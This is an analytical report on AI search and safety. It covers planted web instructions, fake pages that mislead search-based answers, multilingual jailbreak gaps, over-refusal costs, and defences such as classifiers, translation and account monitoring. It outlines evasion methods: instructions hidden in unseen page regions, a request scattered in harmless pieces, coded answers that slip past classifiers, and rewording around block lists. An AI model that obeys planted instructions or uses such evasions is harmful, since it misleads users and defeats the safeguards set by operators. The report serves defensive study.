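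ChatGPT Search and Perplexity Pro differed most in how often they cited the risky addresses they found. ChatGPT Search found about three per query, more than most of the other products, but cited only 13.2% of them. Perplexity Pro found fewer and cited 70.7%. A good answer-writing stage can evidently make up for poor search results.

Most products responded more safely to natural questions than to keywords. The number of ChatGPT Search responses free of risky links rose from 39 with keywords to 60 with questions. Kimi and Doubao did worse with questions. Both refused certain blunt keywords, such as "gambling", but answered when the same word appeared in an ordinary English question. This looks like the weakness of a block list, although Luo and colleagues suggest the cause is weaker safety training in English.

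Entering a web address was the riskiest way to search. Grok had previously listed 49 accessible addresses only as sources, but it included 48 of them in the answer itself when the researchers entered them directly. The products may treat an address as an instruction to open and summarise the page. In a survey of 120 people, about a fifth said they searched by entering a web address.

In a later comparison, Google and Bing returned malicious links more often than any of the seven conversational search products, even with safe-search filters on. But the researchers had by then reported the malicious addresses they found to the companies behind the seven products, and those companies had begun to fix the problem. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that conversational search is safer.

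A simple fake page can mislead a conversational search product. In one test, the researchers built a website about an invented species, then made a copy with altered facts and a statement that it was the only official source. Perplexity treated the copy as correct with all eight of the language models it offered for the test, and it attached warnings to the original.

### Catching bad links, and good ones

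To reduce these risks, Luo and colleagues built a defence that checks each response before the user sees it. GPT-4.1 looks for signs of fraud and rewrites the response with warnings, while a separate detector examines each link. The team tested three detectors on 204 web addresses and the whole defence on 46 responses that contained a risky link without a warning.

| Detector | Malicious addresses caught | Harmless addresses flagged | Responses that gained a warning |
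|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, using 15 features of the address and page | 83 of 83 | 83 of 121 | 46 of 46 |
| GPT-4.1, reading the address and page code | 67 of 83 | 13 of 121 | 36 of 46 |
| PhishLLM, an existing phishing detector | 2 of 83 | 7 of 121 | 12 of 46 |
| None, with GPT-4.1 rewriting only | – | – | 17 of 46 |

The XGBoost version caught everything by flagging most of the web as untrustworthy. The GPT-4.1 detector is more practical. The paper estimates that using it loses about 10.7% of available information, which is the same as its false alarm rate (13 out of 121).

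False alarms would be a bigger problem in everyday use. In the test, 41% of the addresses were malicious, so 84% of the detector's alarms were correct. If one address in 100 were malicious and the error rates stayed the same, only 7% of its alarms would be correct. Users who saw 13 false alarms for every real one would probably learn to ignore the alarms.

### Adding one unreliable page

*SAFESEARCH* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2026), first posted in September 2025, describes a test. The project is separate from Zhan and colleagues' training method, which has almost the same name, and neither is related to Google's SafeSearch filter.

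In each of the test's 300 cases, a user with no bad intent asks a harmless question, and a search tool returns five real pages and one fake page written by a language model. An automated judge then checks whether the answer passes the fake page's harm on to the user. Five risks have 60 cases each: hidden advertising, bias, harmful advice or code, misinformation, and planted instructions.

Dong and colleagues describe a developer who lost about $2,500 after using code that ChatGPT took from a fraudulent page. They also asked a small model 1,000 health questions with and without search. Its yes-or-no answer changed in 46 cases, often towards accepting an unproven treatment.

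The main test covered 17 models between September and November 2025. When the model received one set of results, the fake page succeeded 63% of the time on average. When the model could run up to three searches of its own choosing, the average was 49%. GPT-4.1-mini had the highest rate, at 90.5% with a single set of results, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest, at 4.6% when it controlled its own searches.

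These rates don't estimate how often real products mislead people. Dong and colleagues kept only cases where the fake page had already fooled a small model, Qwen3-8B. They also had to leave out commercial search products, because an outsider can't insert a page into their results.

Fake pages containing misinformation succeeded most often, and those containing planted instructions succeeded least often. When GPT-5 controlled its own searches, it never followed a planted instruction in these tests, but other kinds of fake page still misled it. False claims about a medicine look much like true ones, so they stand out less on a web page than instructions do.

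Making GPT-4.1-mini search more reduced how often it passed on the harm from a fake page. The rate was 74% when the model could run up to nine searches but stop early, and 37% when it had to run all nine. But the fake page appeared only in the first set of results, so every later search returned genuine pages. If an attacker filled the web with copies of the fake page, the model would have fewer genuine results to check it against.

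A reminder in the prompt that websites may be unreliable made little difference. Screening the results with GPT-4.1-mini first roughly halved the success rate. So the same model could identify many bad pages when it only had to screen them, but relied on them when answering a question.

More capable models may also be more exposed because they search more. *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads* (2026), from October, describes a test in which models were given lists of seven options containing invented concepts, and a planted search result linked an invented concept to harm. Such results could steer some models' choices. Within each family, the stronger models looked up the unfamiliar concepts more often, and the most easily steered models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the Claude models, also searched frequently.

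### Instructions planted in web pages

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) examined how common indirect prompt injection is on the public web. The study searched 1.2 billion addresses from an October 2025 web archive for thousands of known phrases, then checked the matches. It confirmed 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. The search would have missed unfamiliar wordings, and probably most instructions in languages other than English.

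Site owners wrote about 80% of the instructions, often to confuse or identify AI systems that collect their pages rather than to attack users. The most common type was a request for random numbers. Others were meant to improve how an AI system describes a person or business. Including those found in two other sources, about 70% of the instructions were in parts of a page that a browser doesn't display, so a user who opened the page to check an answer wouldn't see them.

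Models rarely obeyed instructions contained in web pages. Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials in which they asked 13 models to summarize pages with such instructions. Smaller models complied up to 8% of the time when they received a page as plain text. Compliance fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the page kept its structure, presumably because the structure helps a model distinguish a comment or a heading from the main text. An operator can therefore lower the risk by preserving the structure of the pages it passes to the model.

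Skilled attackers succeed more often than the average website does. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts on 13 models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. Unlike an ordinary website owner, the attackers could see the whole conversation, but they also had to hide the effect from the user. Attacks that beat the most robust models also worked on many of the others, but attacks that beat weak models rarely worked on strong ones.

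These agents used tools, wrote code or operated computers, so the rates don't transfer directly to a product that only answers questions. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports an average rate of 19.6% for 19 models working at a computer's command line, which doesn't transfer directly either. An attacker also has much less to gain from a search product that can't send email or run code, where the likely harm is a slanted answer or a bad link.

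### Does the language of the question matter?

There is very little evidence on how the language of a question changes what a product retrieves or how well it filters the results. Luo and colleagues compared conversational products with Google and Bing in six languages, but combined the results across languages. In *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, Nawal and colleagues used only English pages and caution that the effect could differ in other languages, because safety training and the supply of web pages vary by language. In a separate experiment in several languages, they gave each model a page, so the results couldn't show what a search would have found.

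ADL found a shortage of citations in Persian answers, and de la Fuente and colleagues found one in Spanish answers. Neither finding shows whether the pages behind those answers were more dangerous.

A company could investigate this by sending the same question in English and Finnish, then using its logs to compare the search queries, the pages returned and the pages its filters removed. It could then give the model the English pages with the Finnish question. If the answer became safer, the Finnish search results would be the cause. If it stayed the same, the problem would more likely be how the model handles Finnish. Outsiders can't run this test on most products because they see only the answer and the sources the product displays.

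## Which defences work across languages and wordings, and what do they cost?

A company that wants its refusals to work in Swahili as well as in English has four main options. It can train the model on refusals in more languages, train it to act on the meaning of a request in any language, translate text into English before checking it, or run a separate classifier that covers many languages. A product can combine these, but it would still need instruction-hierarchy training against overrides and safer search training against bad pages.

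Each option takes money or computing power. It may also make the product refuse more harmless requests, and that cost is easy to underestimate.

### Why a good filter can block mostly harmless queries

Suppose a product receives 10 million queries, of which 0.1% are harmful. A filter catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. It stops 9,500 harmful queries and misses 500, but it also blocks 99,900 harmless ones. Because harmless queries far outnumber harmful ones, only about one in 12 blocked queries is harmful.

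In general, if *h* is the share of queries that are harmful, *c* is the share of those that the filter catches, and *f* is the share of harmless queries that it blocks, then

share of blocks that are correct = *hc* ÷ [*hc* + (1 − *h*)*f*]

*f* would have to be about 0.095% or lower for at least half the blocks in this example to be correct. Researchers often test filters on sets in which half the requests are harmful, where a 1% error rate looks excellent.

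Most classifiers give each query a score, and the company chooses the score at which a query is blocked. Suppose a stricter setting catches 99% of harmful queries but wrongly blocks 3% of the others. It stops 400 more harmful queries and blocks 199,800 more harmless ones, or about 500 for each additional harmful query stopped. That might be worthwhile for nerve agents but not for insults, so using the same setting for every subject makes little sense.

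An average can also hide a high rate of blocked harmless queries in a language with little traffic. If 1% of the traffic is in Yoruba, the filter could block 10% of harmless Yoruba queries and 0.9% of the others, and its overall rate would still be about 1%.

### Training on refusals in more languages

The obvious remedy is to translate the safety training. *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (2023), which introduced MultiJail, proposed a method for this called Self-Defence. It starts with English examples that pair harmful requests with safe replies and ordinary requests with useful ones. The model translates these examples into other languages, and developers then train it on the translations. The ordinary examples are meant to stop the model from learning to refuse everything.

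In *English as Defense Proxy*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) compared Self-Defence with other kinds of training on Llama 3 8B, measuring unsafe rates on MultiJail and usefulness with multiple-choice exams. This Peking University team is separate from the two Zhang teams mentioned earlier.

| Training | Unsafe rate in low-resource languages | English exam | Exam in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
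| None | 25.1% | 61% | 47.0% |
| Translated refusals | 2.0% | 56% | 25.2% |
| Translated refusals plus general examples | 6.9% | 53% | 10.1% |
| Self-Defence | 16.4% | 54% | 32.5% |
| English proxy | 0.1% | 61% | 44.2% |

Training on translated refusals made the model much safer but nearly useless outside English, where it scored little or no better than the roughly 25% expected from guessing among four options. Zhang and colleagues say the model had learned to refuse whatever the input. The same training barely lowered the scores of a DeepSeek model, but that model had scored only 31.6% beforehand, so its scores had little room to fall.

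Adding safety data can make a model less safe. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* describes an attempt to teach open models to refuse harmful requests by training them on responses from OpenAI's o1-mini. Jailbreak success rose by up to 16.6 percentage points until the researchers removed o1-mini's ambiguous refusals from the training examples.

### English as a proxy

The last row of the table shows E-Proxy, the method that Zhang and colleagues propose. It grew out of an experiment in which they varied the language of the question and the language of the answer separately. Llama 3 gave unsafe answers 18.8% of the time when the question and answer were both in a low-resource language. The rate was 13.0% when only the question was in English, and 2.9% when only the answer was in English. Most of the weakness therefore seemed to arise when the model answered rather than when it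 read the question.

To build the training set, the researchers took 50 harmful requests in English and added an instruction to answer in a particular language. They paired each request with a standard refusal in that language and repeated this for ten languages, which gave 500 examples without any need to translate the harmful requests. The English request triggers the model's existing tendency to refuse, and the training links that tendency to refusals in languages such as Swahili or Thai.

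E-Proxy cut the average unsafe rate across all ten languages from 10.9% to 0.22% in Llama 3, and from 22.4% to 0.92% in the DeepSeek model. The method takes very little compute. Zhang and colleagues suggest it preserves usefulness because training on English requests changes the model's weights less than training on translated ones.

The results don't cover any language absent from training. The model saw no harmful requests in Swahili during this training, but it did see refusals in Swahili and every other test language. It is unknown whether E-Proxy would help in Zulu without Zulu refusals. The exams also don't measure over-refusal on sensitive subjects.

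### LASA and the layer where languages meet

*LASA* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, April 2026) presents a method meant to avoid training a model separately in each language. The method uses the fact that requests with the same meaning in different languages can lie close together in a model's middle layers.

1. Find the layer where meaning matters most. The researchers run the same requests through the model in several languages. At each layer, they calculate how tightly the activations group by meaning and how tightly they group by language, using silhouette scores. They choose the layer where the first score exceeds the second by the most. In Llama 3.1 8B this is layer 14 of 32.
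2. Train a small network to read that layer and label a request harmful or harmless. The rest of the model stays fixed during this step, and the network adds less than 0.2% to its size.
3. Train the model to use the label. When the small network detects harm, the system adds a sentence telling the model to refuse in the user's language. Otherwise, the model answers normally.

The safety training used only English, Chinese and Korean. The table shows the rate of unsafe replies in two languages left out of that training. ORPO, an ordinary training method that teaches a model to prefer safe replies, used the same three languages.

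| Model and language | Requests | Before | ORPO | LASA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Swahili | MultiJail | 46% | 28% | 8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Bengali | MultiJail | 39% | 13% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Swahili | MultiJail | 56% | 45% | 13% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Bengali | MultiJail | 27% | 12% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Swahili | HarmBench | 58% | 23% | 16% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Bengali | HarmBench | 65% | 15% | 17% |
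| Qwen2.5 7B, Swahili | HarmBench | 86% | 56% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Bengali | HarmBench | 52% | 14% | 16% |

In Swahili, LASA did much better than any of the six ordinary training methods in the study. In Bengali, it beat ORPO on MultiJail and roughly matched it on HarmBench. Across all ten test languages and both sets of requests, LASA cut Llama's average unsafe rate from 24.7% to 2.8%. That average includes the three languages used in training, so the Swahili and Bengali results are better evidence of how well the method generalises.

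The choice of layer seems to matter. When Yang and colleagues attached the small network to Llama's last layer, the average unsafe rate was 8.0%, compared with 4.4% for the best ordinary method.

LASA can use only the meaning the model has already extracted from a request. In the Qwen2.5 family, the small network classified Swahili requests more accurately in models that scored higher on a Swahili knowledge test, although the gains levelled off. LASA would probably do little in a language the model handles very poorly, and Twi may be such a language for the models Oppong and colleagues studied.

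LASA is also weaker when users only hint at what they want. Yang and colleagues tested requests written partly in emojis. LASA's unsafe rate was 3% when the emojis matched the words closely. When the model had to infer the meaning, LASA's rate was 11% and ORPO's was 4%.

General exam scores held steady in English and rose slightly in other languages. But the researchers left out requests that could be either harmful or harmless, so the study provides little evidence about over-refusal. LASA also requires access to the model's activations, so a company that rents a closed model can't add it. Calibrating the existing harm signal, as Aziz and colleagues did with 64 examples per language, requires the same access.

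### Translating into English before checking

An operator without that access can translate each message into English and run an English classifier on the translation, while the model can still answer the original. The operator can check answers the same way. One good English classifier then covers every language the translation software handles.

*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* cites work by Bell and colleagues (2025) on detecting toxic comments. For most low-resource languages, translating the comments into English and using an English classifier worked better than using a multilingual classifier. Harmful requests differ from toxic comments, but a multilingual classifier may also be worse at detecting them than an English classifier with a translator.

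The advantage of translation depends on the classifier. Yang and colleagues had people check GPT-4o's safety labels on 200 pairs of requests and answers across ten languages. GPT-4o was right 96.5% of the time when given the original answers and 95.5% when given Google translations. In Swahili the figures were 80% and 75%, probably a difference of one answer. Translation helps when the translator handles the language much better than the classifier does, but a strong classifier may gain nothing from it.

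Translation adds a step to every query, and checking the answer adds another. That second step is awkward for a product that displays its answer as the model writes it, because a translator often needs the rest of a sentence to translate the beginning correctly. Translation errors can also hide the harm in a request, and they are likely to be more common when a request mixes languages or uses an unusual script.

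Zhang and colleagues tested a version that needs no translator, instructing the model to think and answer in English. In low-resource languages, Llama 3's unsafe rate fell from 25.1% to 5.4%. The drawback is that someone who asks a question in Swahili gets the answer in English.

### Separate multilingual classifiers

A multilingual classifier avoids the translation step, but only for the languages it supports. According to *PL-Guard* (2025), Meta's widely used Llama Guard supports eight: English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai. *SEALGuard* (2025), which covers Southeast Asian languages, warns that unsafe requests can get past such classifiers simply because they are in another language.

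Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025) built PolyGuard, a classifier for 17 languages, and released its 1.91 million training examples. About 1.47 million are machine translations from an English safety dataset, and the rest come from real conversations with chatbots. Llama Guard 3 and GPT-4o labelled the English examples, and a third model settled disagreements. The researchers gave each translation the same label as its original, then trained small open models on all the examples.

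They report F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of alarms that are correct) with recall (the share of harmful text that the classifier catches):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

PolyGuard scored 87.1 on harmful requests in the 17 languages, compared with 68.0 for Llama Guard 3. A version with half a billion parameters scored 83.8, so it keeps most of the improvement with a small fraction of the computation.

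PolyGuard still does better in English. On the MultiJail benchmark it scored 93.9 in English and 86.4 in the other languages, and on XSafety it scored 72.1 in English and 35.3 in the others. On requests that mix several languages it scored 88.6, compared with 94.1 for the English versions. It covers 17 languages, none of them African.

The labels are also unreliable. When Kumar and colleagues asked people to judge a sample, agreement was only 0.46 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Some of the errors counted against a classifier are therefore cases on which people disagree.

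### MLJailDe

In June 2026, Jiang, Xu and colleagues released MLJailDe, a newer detector focused on low-resource languages, in *One Jailbreak, Many Tongues*. They started with 540 English training prompts, half jailbreaks and half harmless, and had a language model translate each one three times into ten languages, including Bengali, Burmese and Swahili.

They then translated every version back into English and discarded those whose meaning had changed. In a second check, a translated harmless prompt had to produce an answer similar to the original's, and a translated jailbreak had to keep working. This left 2,232 harmless prompts and 1,239 jailbreaks, including the English ones.

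The detector is a small language model with two training goals. The first is to place jailbreaks in all languages close together in the model's internal space and far from harmless prompts. The second is to classify prompts as jailbreaks or harmless, with each jailbreak counting 1.8 times as much as a harmless prompt because there are fewer jailbreaks.

On 660 test prompts, 60 in each of 11 languages, the jailbreak detector MLJailDe reached an F1 score of 98.5%, which corresponds to catching 321 of 330 jailbreaks with one false alarm. When trained only on English, it caught 10.6% of the jailbreaks. GPT-5, given a simple instruction to label each prompt safe or unsafe, caught 329 but flagged about 30 harmless prompts. MLJailDe processed 38 prompts a second, compared with 0.07 for GPT-5.

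To test their defence on unfamiliar languages, Jiang and colleagues left each of the ten languages out of training in turn. The average F1 score was 97.1%. Burmese scored lowest, at 87.7%, and the defence missed five of its 30 jailbreaks. Most of the other languages had a close relative in the training set, such as Gujarati for Marathi or Telugu for Tamil, but Burmese had none. The average may therefore be too optimistic for languages unrelated to those in training.

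The single false alarm also came from a better-than-average run. Over five runs, the detector averaged six or seven false alarms in 330 harmless prompts, or about 2%. At that rate, it would block about 200,000 harmless queries out of the 10 million in the earlier example. The headline score is probably too high as well, because it equals the best score the researchers saw when they checked the detector on the test prompts at each stage of training.

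MLJailDe may be less useful against plain translation than its results suggest. The prompts in its speed test averaged 1,526 tokens, far longer than a translated one-line request. A detector that has learned to recognise elaborate jailbreaks could miss a short, direct question in Zulu.

### Classifiers that start from written rules

Anthropic generates most of its classifiers' training examples from written rules. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, in which the rules form a "constitution" that lists permitted and forbidden subjects. For example, the constitution permits explanations of household chemicals and forbids help with purifying restricted ones.

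A model without safety training writes requests and answers for each category. Software then translates and paraphrases them and adds known jailbreak methods. A classifier trained on many forms of a forbidden request is less likely to depend on any particular wording. The company trains one classifier to check requests and another to check answers as the model writes them, so the product can cut off an answer mid-sentence.

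In an automated test about chemical weapons, the system went from refusing 14% of jailbreak attempts to refusing over 95%. Its refusal rate on real traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, which would be 38,000 extra refusals in the 10-million-query example. It also used 23.7% more computing power.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that takes far less compute to run. The paper reports two weaknesses that attackers had found in the earlier design. Attackers could scatter a request in harmless-looking pieces through a longer text, or get the model to answer in a code that looked innocent to a classifier that hadn't seen the question. The new classifier therefore reads the question and answer together.

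That alone made the system about 50% more expensive, so the team added a cheap first stage. This stage can be oversensitive because a flag only sends the exchange to a better classifier. In the 10-million-query example, the filter flagged 9,500 harmful queries and 99,900 harmless ones. If a second classifier confirmed 97% of the flagged harmful queries and 2% of the flagged harmless ones, the product would stop 9,215 harmful queries and only 1,998 harmless ones. The expensive check would run on about 1% of the traffic.

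In the final system, the first stage is a probe, a simple formula applied to activations that the model has already computed, so it adds almost no computation. It passes about 5.5% of exchanges to a second classifier, and the system combines the two scores. The probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes, so they work better together than two classifiers of the same kind.

The team paid people to attack each design with eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got detailed answers to more than five of the questions.

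| Design | Computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Real queries flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer checks | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Question and answer read together | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in cost is clear, but the gain in robustness is less certain because the counts are so small. At the first design's rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average. If attempts were independent, they would turn up one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Cunningham and colleagues also compare the final 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but their rebuilt version of the earlier design flagged only 0.073%.

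A flag rate of 0.05% means about 5,000 flags in 10 million queries. Such a system couldn't catch 9,500 harmful queries, so its low flag rate is reassuring only if requests for help with these weapons are much rarer than 0.1% of traffic, which they probably are. But a classifier for all kinds of harm would face many more harmful and borderline queries, so its flag rate would be unlikely to stay at 0.05%.

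Anthropic uses translation to vary its classifiers' training examples, but it doesn't break down its headline results by language, so they can't show whether the classifiers protect as well in Swahili as in English.

### What happens when attackers adapt

A fair test of a defence has to let people change a request after a refusal and try again. Of the defences described here, only Anthropic's classifiers have been tested this way. E-Proxy, LASA, PolyGuard and MLJailDe have been tested only on fixed lists of requests.

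In the first round of testing, Anthropic invited 405 people and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly all the forbidden questions. They spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more without finding one, but the early prototype they tested also refused far too many harmless requests. One apparent success came from a fault in the surrounding software, which let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged an answer.

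The final 2026 system withstood about 1,700 hours of attacks, and again nobody found a universal jailbreak. But experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version without the probe, using automated tools and a lot of effort. A bounty that nobody wins doesn't prove that a system is secure against the most skilled attackers.

An attack that gets past a model's safeguards can also make its answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues applied two evasion methods to a set of hard science questions, and Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and 32.3% with the other. Someone who used either method to get instructions for a dangerous process would be relying on a model that had become much worse at science. The difference between the two results suggests that a better method could preserve more of the model's ability.

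The design of each untested defence suggests its likely weak point. Attackers might get past LASA by implying what they want, as the emoji results suggest. A system that translates first is vulnerable to text that the model understands but the translator doesn't. PolyGuard's developers promised to publish the model, which would let attackers test thousands of wordings on it in private before sending one to a product that uses it.

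A product with defences against translation still needs defences against jailbreaks in English. Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025), in *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, tested six models in ten languages. In high-resource languages, the models tended to be safer when given plain requests but more vulnerable to jailbreaks. Asking a model to check its own answer and using small multilingual classifiers both helped, but how much depended on the language and the model.

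### Why blocking known phrases does little

A company can add a phrase to a block list in minutes, so this is the natural response to a jailbreak that is spreading online. It stops people who copy the phrase exactly, but anyone else can get around it by changing a word. If the film club blocks a five-word request for an ending, and each word has four possible substitutes or spellings, a member can choose from 1,024 versions. The same number in each of 20 languages would make more than 20,000.

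Blocking single words instead of whole phrases catches more wordings, but it also blocks harmless text, as in Microsoft's example of the word "gay". Jiang and colleagues describe rule-based filters as fast but weak against new attacks, which is consistent with Kevin Liu's second success with Bing.

### What account-level monitoring adds

Checking each message separately gives an attacker unlimited fresh starts. A company that looks at the whole account can treat repeated refusals as evidence.

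Counting each user's flags can identify attackers even when a filter is too inaccurate to justify much action on a single message. If a filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages and its errors are independent, an ordinary user who sends 100 messages has about a 0.3% chance of being flagged five or more times. If the filter catches 95% of harmful messages, someone who makes 50 harmful attempts will be flagged about 47 times. A threshold of five flags would therefore identify nearly every such attacker.

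The errors aren't independent, because a toxicologist or a crime novelist may trigger the same filter every day, so five flags should lead to human review, not an automatic ban. Reviews take staff time, and someone at the company may read private conversations.

Monitoring could still add a good deal to a strong classifier. Bounty hunters took 30 hours to find the one high-risk vulnerability in Anthropic's final system, or about 3,400 attempts at their average pace. They could keep trying after a block, but a customer who did the same would be easy to notice, and the company could close the account long before the attack worked.

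A banned user can open another account, as the Tumbler Ridge attacker did, and products that work without a login have much less history to examine. Monitoring also relies on classifiers. If they miss harmful requests in Zulu, a user who writes only in Zulu will get few flags, however many harmful requests they send.

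## Why has a weakness known since 2023 not been removed everywhere?

Many smaller models still refuse harmful requests far less often in Swahili or Yoruba than in English, although the leading models have narrowed the gap and researchers have published methods that greatly reduce it. The gap persists partly because it is technically difficult to close, but also because of what researchers study, what companies test, who pays for the testing and who suffers when a safeguard fails.

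The facts behind most of these causes are documented, but their effect is conjecture. For example, it is easy to count the papers that study only English, but much harder to show that this focus on English makes a product unsafe in Hausa.

### Most safety research covers only English

*The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) counted how many safety papers look beyond English. Two of the researchers had also run the 2023 test of GPT-4. The team searched the abstracts of papers from ACL conferences and workshops, which specialise in language technology, for the words "safe" and "safety", and found nearly 300 papers from 2020 to 2024. They discarded the 28% that had nothing to do with the safety of language models and recorded which languages the rest studied.

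| Year | English only | Other languages included | Share with other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6 | 1 | 14% |
| 2021 | 8 | 3 | 27% |
| 2022 | 11 | 2 | 15% |
| 2023 | 26 | 8 | 24% |
| 2024 | 118 | 35 | 23% |

Yong and colleagues conclude that the gap is widening, and measured in number of papers it grew from five to 83. But multilingual research has roughly kept pace with the field. The share of papers that looked beyond English was about the same in 2024 as in 2023, and higher than in 2020.

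Most languages also get less attention than the totals suggest. English appeared in nearly ten times as many papers as Chinese, which came second. Swahili and Telugu appeared mainly in studies of many languages, and Afrikaans appeared in only one paper, which covered about 30 languages. A study that broad has little room to examine what harmful requests in Afrikaans look like. Of the English-only papers, 50.6% never mentioned that the language was English.

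The count could be off in either direction. Yong and colleagues chose these venues because they expected them to be the most linguistically diverse, so research published elsewhere may focus even more on English. But the search would have missed, for example, a paper on offensive language in Nepali that didn't contain the word "safety".

The August 2026 review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* covers more recent work. The reviewers collected about 1,500 records from three databases and cut them to 242 by removing duplicates and filtering by keyword. They then used Claude Sonnet, an Anthropic model, to narrow these to 70, and kept 50. They report that the model excluded nothing useful. They considered only studies written in English, which is an awkward limitation for a review of low-resource languages.

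The training methods and classifiers that the reviewers describe as adapted to low-resource languages all date from 2025 or 2026, so companies had few published remedies to copy in the first two years after the weakness became known. Tests for African languages are still scarce. The reviewers name three, and one of them mainly tests truthfulness.

The reviewers suggest that these shortages reinforce each other. Models learn little of a language in their basic training, which limits what safety training can achieve, and a lack of good tests hides the failures. This is plausible but still conjecture. Large companies have their own researchers, and the leading models improved even though most published work was still about English.

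### What testing one more language takes

Albanian has about 7.5 million speakers and no close relatives among the Indo-European languages. It apparently had no safety test of its own until *AlbanianLLMSafety* (Zaghouani, Aldous and Fejzullaj, 2026) described one.

The 2,951 prompts cover 11 categories of harm, including self-harm, radicalisation and dangerous health advice, with a written rule for what belonged in each. Native authorship was central to the design, so the prompts were written in Albanian rather than translated. They average under nine tokens because real users tend to type short questions. Some are written as if by a young or vulnerable person, and others as if by a malicious one. A project manager then checked that every prompt fitted one category and removed duplicates.

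The test prompts are in Standard Albanian and leave out the Gheg and Tosk dialects and local slang, so Zaghouani and colleagues warn that the test may underestimate the risks. Google Translate produced the English versions, which nobody systematically corrected.

A developer who obtains the prompts still has to grade the answers, and a refusal isn't always the right answer. A teenager who mentions self-harm, for example, needs support, so the grader has to judge tone as well as content.

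A judge model can do some of this work, but its reliability varies between languages in ways that are hard to predict. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test by government AI institutes and offices from Asia, Europe, Africa, Australia and Canada. They tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in English and nine other languages. Both people and a judge model graded the answers.

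Human graders and the automated judge disagreed on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin and 8.3% in French. In Swahili, Malay, Cantonese and English they disagreed on no more than 5%. A company therefore can't assume that it needs human graders only for languages with little text. The graders and the judge disagreed most often over answers that opened with a warning and then gave harmful content, which the judge often accepted.

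Translation took more work than expected too. Software translating into Cantonese kept slipping into Mandarin, and a native speaker had to edit the results heavily. Some prompts also no longer worked as tests in another country. One asked for help that would have infringed the copyright of T. S. Eliot's "The Waste Land", but the Canadian team pointed out that the poem is out of copyright in Canada.

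None of these researchers gives a price, but a rough estimate of the hours is possible. If a native speaker took two minutes per answer, grading all 2,951 Albanian answers would take about 98 hours. Twenty languages would take nearly 2,000 hours, about a year's work for one person, and the grading would have to be repeated for each new model. Claude Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September 2026, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced its successor ten weeks later.

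Sampling greatly reduces this work. Grading 300 random answers would take ten hours and measure an unsafe rate of 10% to within about 3.4 percentage points. The need for native speakers is well documented, but cost is a weak explanation for gaps at the largest companies, which could afford a few reviewers for each major language. Cost better explains gaps at small companies and in languages where qualified reviewers are hard to find.

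### What developers report

A company's main public record of its own tests is the system card or model card, a report it publishes with a new model. The table compares cards from three developers. Google's card covers an older model than the other two.

| Model | Languages in the safety tests | What the developer reports |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Seven, all named | Harmless responses and over-refusals, pooled across languages |
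| GPT-6 Astra | No separate heading for languages | Safe completions, jailbreaks and prompt injection |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | "Multiple languages" | Change from the previous model |

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) is the most specific. The company tested harmful and harmless requests in 16 policy areas in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian. All of these languages have more text available than Swahili or Zulu. Across the seven languages, Claude Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 94.67% of harmful requests through the API without a system prompt, and to 99.53% on Anthropic's own chat site. Both figures exclude the extra safeguards that Anthropic adds in production.

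A pooled rate can hide a weak language, but only up to a point. Suppose each of *n* languages has the same number of prompts, and the average unsafe rate is *u*. The worst possible case is that every failure occurred in one language, so

highest possible unsafe rate in any one language = *n* × *u*

If the prompts were divided evenly among these seven languages, no language could have an unsafe rate above about 3.3% on the chat site, where the overall unsafe rate, *u*, is 0.47%. Through the API, *u* is 5.33%, so the limit would be about 37%. Under that assumption, the published figures rule out a large gap between the languages on the chat site, but not through the API.

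OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra has sections on jailbreaks, images and users under 18, but no heading for languages in its safety and robustness chapters. The same chapters of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) also lack one. OpenAI may well include several languages in its other tests, so the missing heading doesn't show that it tests only in English.

In its *Technical report*, OpenAI gives results by language for gpt-oss-safeguard, its open safety classifier, but they come from a general-knowledge exam in 14 languages. OpenAI cautions that the exam doesn't directly assess how well the model classifies content under a policy.

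Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* reports a change of about 0.1 percentage points in multilingual safety from Gemini 3.0 Pro, based on automated tests. This figure doesn't show how often either model fails.

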